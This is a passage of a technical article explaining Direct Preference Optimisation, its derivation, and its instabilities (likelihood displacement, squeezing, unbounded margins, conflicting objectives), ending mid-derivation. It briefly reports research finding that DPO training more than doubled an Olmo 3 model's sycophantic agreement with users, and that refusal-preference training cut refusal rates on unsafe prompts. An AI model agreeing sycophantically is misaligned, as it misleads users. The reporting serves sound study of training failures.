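# Direct Preference Optimisation and its instabilities with multiple preferences

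## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the marked response (the chosen one) more probable relative to the other (the rejected one). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback and derived it from the same mathematical objective. The derivation assumes that "better" means one thing. Developers usually want several things from a model at once, such as helpful answers and a refusal to assist with harm, and the pairs that express these aims can conflict. How training behaves when they do depends on the form of the DPO loss and the assumptions behind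 it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model may simply continue with more questions, first about Germany and then about Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses, which it learns to reproduce token by token using the same loss as before. Around the time of ChatGPT, about ten thousand examples were enough, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. SFT doesn't show the model what to avoid, because all of its examples are responses to imitate.

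Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human comparisons of responses. A model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generates two responses to a prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), then generates new responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy that moves too far from the reference will produce text that the reward model scores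 too highly. The procedure is computationally demanding. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four networks in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates expected reward), along with settings that need careful tuning.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, RLHF needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

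$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. To train a reward model, developers choose the parameters that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising $-\log\sigma$ of the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over the pairs.

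### The derivation

The derivation begins with the goal that RLHF pursues in its last stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is the penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same responses. The divergence is zero when the policy and reference model are identical and grows as they become more different. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

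Both terms average over the same responses, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, together with the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

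With this definition, the bracket equals $\log(\pi/\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The average of the first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and the second term does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A smaller β makes differences in reward matter more. For example, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.2, at β = 1 and by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, at β = 0.1.

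The formula looks useless as a training method, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response,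 $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, $N$ for the number of pairs and $\rho_\theta$ for the log-ratio between policy and reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as the reward and is known as the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that using this form does not limit the choices or optimal policies that the reward can represent. Rewards that differ only by a term that depends solely on the prompt lead to the same choices and the same optimal policy. Each such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive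 probability.

For each pair, DPO uses four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reference model doesn't change during training, so its two values can be computed once beforehand. The policy generates no text during training. The original experiments used a learning rate of one millionth, with β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation. Lambert recalls that adoption lagged for some months until people found the right data and how low the learning rate had to be.

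### The gradient and one worked pair

Write $m$ for the margin, the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss without the factor β:

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The margin measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its gradient is

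$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the margin is strongly negative, that is, when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by its implicit rewards, and fades towards 0 as the margin grows. (Readers who check this against the original paper should use the main text; the appendix swaps the two responses, which turns the weight upside down.)

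The original paper includes a baseline, unlikelihood training, that uses neither the weight nor the reference model. It only raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarising forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. In DPO, by contrast, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect on training.

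In an invented example, the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and β is 0.1.

| Moment in training | Log-prob. chosen | Log-prob. rejected | Margin | β × margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −40.0 | −38.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Pair ranked wrongly | −42.0 | −35.0 | −5.0 | −0.50 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
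| After one update on this pair | −41.4 | −35.6 | −3.8 | −0.38 | 0.898 | 0.59 |
| Late in training | −39.0 | −67.0 | 30.0 | 3.00 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair begins in the first row, with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$. Suppose updates on other pairs then lower the log-probability of one pair's chosen response by 2 and raise that of its rejected response by 3. The margin is now −2 − 3 = −5, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.5)=0.974$, and the weight is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$.

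If the two log-probabilities could move independently, a step of size 10 would move each by 10 × 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.62, the chosen one up and the rejected one down. The margin would rise to −3.8 and the loss would fall to 0.898. In a real network, both log-probabilities depend on the same parameters, so they do not move independently, and the loss can decrease even if both fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement.

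The margin is relative to the reference model, so a positive margin on a training curve does not necessarily mean that the policy makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. In the example, the reference model makes the rejected response $e^2$, or 7.4, times as probable as the chosen one. At a margin of +1, the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the policy would still produce the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes the more probable one only when the margin passes 2.

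### What the derivation assumes

The Bradley–Terry step assumes that all labellers share a single reward function. Suppose that a hundred people compare a short answer with a thorough one, and sixty prefer the short one. The model fits a reward gap of $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41. It would fit the same gap if all hundred had the same slight preference for the short answer and each picked it 60% of the time. DPO therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between labellers from indecision within each labeller, and in both cases it trains the policy to lean towards the short answer for everybody. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, say that the resulting policy usually favours the majority's preferences at the expense of the minority's.

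A single reward function also forces preferences into a consistent ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each reward gap is about 1, so A must lead C by about 2 and beat it 88% of the time. No reward function can match labels that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The best Bradley–Terry fit to a perfectly symmetrical circle gives all three responses the same reward.

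Pairs also give little information about how strongly the labeller preferred one response to the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the main drawback of pairwise labels, and the DPO loss shares it. A pair whose rejected response has a trivial slip of style and a pair whose rejected response contains a dangerous instruction enter training as the same kind of example, with the same starting weight of 0.5.

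The proof that DPO is equivalent to RLHF shows only that the two have the same optimal policy, and it considers all possible policies and responses. In practice, a training run uses a finite network and, for most prompts, only two responses. The loss does not directly constrain the probability of any other response the policy might generate.

### How researchers measure the result

During training, people usually track the loss, the margin (which many papers report already multiplied by β) and preference accuracy, the share of pairs with a margin above zero. These take little extra compute because they are calculated from the same four log-probabilities. All three are relative to the reference model, so they share the limitation just described. Lambert therefore advises checking samples of the model's writing alongside the margin, since the margin can improve while the writing gets much worse.

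The other common measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge, often another language model, prefers one model's responses to those of a second model or to a fixed set of answers. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 judging against human-written summaries, Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, each at its best sampling setting. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 67 to 70% of those comparisons, depending on how the prompt was worded, and the humans agreed with one another on 65%. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a second human judge, though neither was very reliable on this task.

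DPO's inventors ran these experiments themselves, on models of up to six billion parameters. Lambert reviews several later comparisons that held the data constant or studied the role of freshly generated responses, and concludes that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO and its variants. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO because it is simple, and thinks the choice of data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

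### DPO in current training pipelines

Three years after its introduction, DPO is typically one of several training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data, describes the common recipe as SFT followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 and in Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, the last stage rewards the model for outputs that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

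Developers have changed what they use the middle stage for. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) treats DPO less as a way to instil human values than as a way to raise ability beyond what SFT achieves, using pairs in which the chosen response is clearly more capable than the rejected one. Such pairs can also teach behaviour that developers did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Most of the DPO data came from two blocks of 125,000 pairs each. One block was built by pairing stronger with weaker models, and the other used GPT-4.1 as judge. Training on the first block alone produced more sycophancy than training on the second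 alone.

Large models have also gone through DPO repeatedly. The Ling Team at Ant Group (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, aligned a model of 290 billion parameters in cycles of SFT and DPO, using the best model so far to improve the data for the next cycle. One DPO phase covered truthfulness, relevance, harmlessness and instruction-following together, and a second covered reasoning. The team then noticed that the model had become worse at following formatting instructions, so they added a DPO phase using pairs of responses that had the same reasoning and differed only in format. The score on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination rose from 57.1 to 63.7. Much of that gain presumably came from answers that the grader could now read, so it is better evidence that the model recovered a lost skill than that it gained a new ability.

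Some recent recipes leave DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, improves open-ended quality with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the training signal acts on what the policy currently writes instead of on a fixed set of pairs. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one, though he adds that laboratories are far from agreed on it. DPO is no longer the automatic choice for large developers, but it is still widely used, and its failures are easier to study than those of RLHF because the whole method fits in one loss function.

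### More than one objective

Call each quality that a developer trains for, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, an objective, with its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss. The simplest way to handle two objectives is to add them with weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{help}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}, \qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

This is scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number by a weighted sum. It also happens implicitly when the data is prepared. Pooling and shuffling two datasets of pairs sets $w$ according to their sizes. Averaging several ratings of each response before deciding which of two to mark as chosen fixes the weights in the data, and the loss can't undo this later.

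A model is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. Suppose four models have win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness of (70, 60), (60, 70), (64, 64) and (58, 58). The fourth is not Pareto-optimal, since the third beats it on both objectives. The other three are, and the choice among them depends on what the developer values. The third is a legitimate compromise, but no weighted sum of these scores will select it. With equal weights, it scores 64 and the first two score 65, and any other weighting gives one of the first two a larger lead.

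Four public datasets supply most of the pairs used in experiments on this problem. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human choice between them. Labellers judged some dialogues for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has two labels for each pair, one for the more helpful response and one for the safer response, so the two labels can favour different responses. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt from a range of models, with GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has human ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

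## How DPO becomes unstable with a single preference

DPO can become unstable even when the data contains only one objective. The chosen responses can become less probable during training, and the margin between chosen and rejected responses can grow without limit. Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs is subject to the same two problems, which are then easy to mistake for effects of conflict between the objectives.

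### Both responses can become less probable

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it can fall to zero while the chosen response loses probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the reference model. The only preference pair marks the first as better than the second. A policy that assigns them 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, because giving the rejected response zero probability makes the difference infinite. The chosen response is now less likely than before, and most of the probability is on the third response, which no labeller compared with anything. SFT on the chosen response reaches zero loss only when that response has a probability of 1.

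*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a similar example in which three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and a policy that assigns 0.5, 0 and 0.5 has zero loss. The chosen response becomes slightly more likely under this policy, but the average reward falls from 0.675 to 0.5.

These examples show which outcomes the loss permits, but not which ones training produces. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the logarithm biases training towards lowering the rejected response's probability over raising the chosen one's. Halving a rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.005 widens the margin as much as doubling a chosen response's from 0.3 to 0.6, but requires a much smaller change in probability. Raising β does not help much because, as Liu, Lu and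 colleagues point out, it changes the size of the gradient for any one pair but not its direction.

### Likelihood displacement

Under DPO, chosen responses can lose probability. Several groups had noticed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which responses gain probability instead. They call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

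The smallest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-word answers. Three models of one to eight billion parameters were fine-tuned on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. Each set-up was repeated with ten prompts. The probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was less serious than the size of the drop suggests because the probability went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Earlier explanations had pointed to long responses or to interference between many training pairs, but this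 experiment had neither.

This instability comes from how the model represents tokens. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and that token's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, including the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

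Suppose words have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 3) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −2). A step of (−1, −2) lowers the score of "Never" by 9 and that of "No" by 4, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises "Yes" relative to both. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", half this step lowers "No" to 0.53 and raises "Yes" to 0.46.

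For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts textual changes, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as the cause.

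The most worrying result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than compliance. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. None of this training was for helpfulness, but if the run had also included helpfulness pairs, they would have appeared to cause the drop.

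Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but this means discarding at least 85% of the data. The same paper shows mathematically that extra pairs can push down another prompt's chosen response even when the preferences in those pairs are quite distinct. Interference between examples therefore does not prove that their labels conflict.

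### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for the chosen response to lose probability. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. Suppose that a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of one rejected token $l$, and that the scores $z$ can move freely. Then

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l-\eta(1-\pi_l), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i+\eta\,\pi_i \quad (i\neq l).$$

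When a training step pushes down a rejected token, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, pushing down the last with η = 1 changes them to about 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.004. The rejected token loses less than 0.02, but the most likely token gains 0.11, most of it from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and find it strongest when the rejected token was already improbable, as is common when other models or people wrote the responses.

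While the chosen and rejected responses share the same preceding text, the side effects of pushing the chosen token up cancel those of pushing the rejected token down, at least in this simplified setting. They no longer cancel once the responses diverge. Squeezing therefore can't explain the one-word experiments of Razin and colleagues, where both responses follow the same prompt and the word vectors cause the displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon, but it seems better to use "displacement" for the observed fall in the chosen response's probability and "squeezing" for one of its causes.

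Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of each and unrelated sentences, all of which lost probability during DPO. They also tracked the sequence formed by taking the model's most probable token at every position of the chosen response, and its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). A model that puts this much probability on its most probable tokens is prone to repeating itself. Yin and colleagues later saw the same pattern in small code models, including ones already trained with SFT.

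Ren and Sutherland's counter-intuitive remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO it beat the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% judged by Claude. Both figures had fallen by the sixth epoch.

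Newer papers attribute the instability to different causes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low but whose gradient DPO does not damp enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimiser that avoids them. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the reference model's most probable response, a likely place for displaced probability to collect.

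### Unbounded margins and the IPO loss

Even if the chosen response never lost probability, DPO would have no finite optimum for a pair whose labels all agree. The loss on such a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows and approaches zero only as $m$ goes to infinity. Disagreement between labellers makes the best margin finite. If 80% of them favour the first response, it is $\log(80/20)/\beta$, which is 13.9 at β = 0.1. A larger β normally restrains the policy by shrinking this margin, but when all labellers favour the same response, the best margin is infinite for every β, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability.

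Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and noted that small samples make the problem worse. If the true preference for the first response is 80%, three labellers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because its reward model, which DPO lacks, tends to underfit such labels and so never assigns the infinite rewards that would match them.

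Their replacement, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that labellers prefer the policy's responses, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The loss fits the margin to a target by least squares. In the general form, each pair counts in both orders, with a target of 1/β when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second (the paper writes τ for β). Averaging the two orders gives, up to a constant,

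$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

For a single pair taken alone, the best margins at β = 0.1 are as follows.

| Labels favouring the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO also reduces a margin that exceeds its target, which DPO never does when the labels agree. But the IPO loss still depends only on the margin between the responses. If the target margin is 5, the loss is at its minimum even when the chosen response has lost 20 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 25. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with IPO and found similar displacement.

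### Adding a term for the chosen response

The obvious repair for displacement is to give the chosen response a term of its own. Arka Pal and colleagues did this in 2024 with DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_\theta(y_w))\big]\Big).$$

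Below that level, the push on the chosen response is 1 + λ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. Above it, DPOP is ordinary DPO. The penalty discourages a fall but doesn't ask for a rise. It doesn't even rule out the policy at 0.2, 0 and 0.8, since a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite margin. (The 2026 penalty on the reference model's most probable response also goes by the name DPOP, and is a different loss.)

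Regularised Preference Optimisation (RPO), from Liu, Lu and colleagues, adds an SFT loss outside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Liu, Lu and colleagues write α as ηβ, where η is a separate setting. They were not the first to combine the two losses, but they contribute a reason for doing so. They look for the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward function, which fits the labels while giving the policy as little reward as possible. Under some conditions, this search reduces to minimising the combined loss. In the three-response example, only the policy with probabilities 1, 0 and 0 now reaches zero loss.

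Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss introduces a weight, α, that is hard to choose. The combined loss pushes up the chosen response with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)+\alpha$, where $m$ is the margin. The DPO part shrinks as the margin grows but α doesn't, so training gradually turns into plain SFT. Cho and colleagues note that at the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is at least ten times as strong as the DPO part from the start. In their 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, DPO lowered the probability of both responses. DPOP and the combined loss both raised the probability of the chosen response, but the combined loss pushed it towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model, while DPOP kept the policy close.

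Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a blend of that probability and the reference model's. With an equal blend, driving the rejected response all the way to zero only halves the blended value, so the loss cannot vanish unless the chosen response rises too. They compared the methods on instruction-following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

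| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO + SFT loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The inventors' own method scores highest in every column, but it leads the runner-up by about a point at most, and each setting was run only once. DPOP beats the combined loss on both tests with the smaller model but trails it on IFEval with the larger one. These results are weak evidence that any of the repairs raises scores, whatever their effect on the probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Neither DPOP nor RPO caps the margin, since both retain DPO's log-sigmoid.

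### What the faults look like on a training curve

In displacement, the chosen response's log-probability falls steadily while the loss falls and the margin and preference accuracy improve. A developer who plots only loss, margin and accuracy will miss it. In squeezing, the probability of the model's most likely tokens also rises. When the margin is unbounded, the rejected response's log-probability keeps falling long after accuracy has levelled off, and the KL divergence from the reference model usually grows.

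All of these instabilities are drift or decay, rather than oscillation, in which the policy moves repeatedly towards one preference and back towards another. For a single pair, the DPO gradient always pushes the margin up, and it weakens as the margin grows. Over a whole dataset, small enough steps on one fixed loss always reduce that loss, so the policy can't return to a state it has left. Random batches and a high learning rate will make the curves jagged, but that is not oscillation in this sense. Training on one objective's pairs alone, with the same settings, is a useful control. If the probability of its chosen responses falls there too, the fall can be explained without a second objective.

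## What it means for preferences to conflict

Two objectives can conflict in several ways. They may give the same pair of responses opposite labels. The labels may come from groups of people who want different things. The objectives may have separate prompts, yet training on them may still push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Preferences that are reasonable individually can also form a cycle that no ranking fits. Papers on multi-objective training tend to call all of these "conflict", although the policy that minimises the DPO loss differs between them.

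### Two objectives that label one pair in opposite ways

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Response A explains how to do it with a wedge and a rod. Response B declines and suggests a locksmith. A labeller who judges helpfulness picks A, and one who judges safety picks B. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference conflict as a pair of responses, like this one, on which at least two objectives have different labels.

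No reward function can satisfy both labels, because it has to put either A or B higher. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for any number of objectives and points to UltraFeedback, where the criteria often rank the same responses differently. The objectives themselves may still be compatible. A third response that explains how a roadside service checks ownership and opens the car could beat A on safety and B on helpfulness.

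Let $m$ be the margin of A over B on a conflicting pair. The helpfulness loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ and the safety loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$. Both are positive, and their sum is lowest at $m=0$ and rises on either side. The two losses are therefore not quite the exact opposites that Li and colleagues describe, which would cancel when added with equal weights. Their gradients do point in opposite directions, but are equal in size only at $m=0$. As the margin moves further in favour of one label, the gradient from the other label's loss grows. At β = 0.1 and $m=20$, the helpfulness gradient raises the margin with a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12, while the safety gradient lowers it with a weight of 0.88.

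### Groups of people who disagree

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking people whether the availability of overseas products is good for their country. Suppose response A says yes, because prices fall, and response B says no, because local firms close. If 60% of a town prefers A and the rest prefer B, the dataset contains opposite labels for the same pair, as it did for the locked car, and the DPO loss treats the two cases identically.

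It is less clear what a developer should want here. One good policy works for everyone in the case of the locked car, but a model that always says yes to the trade question leaves out 40% of the town. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. The paper suggests that a model's answers should ideally reflect that range, and that a model fails to do this if it picks the first option 99% of the time.

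### What DPO does with pooled opposite labels

Let a share $p$ of the labels on a pair prefer A. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad L'(m)=\beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta m)-p\big].$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(\beta m)=p$. Since σ always increases, this happens at only one margin:

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

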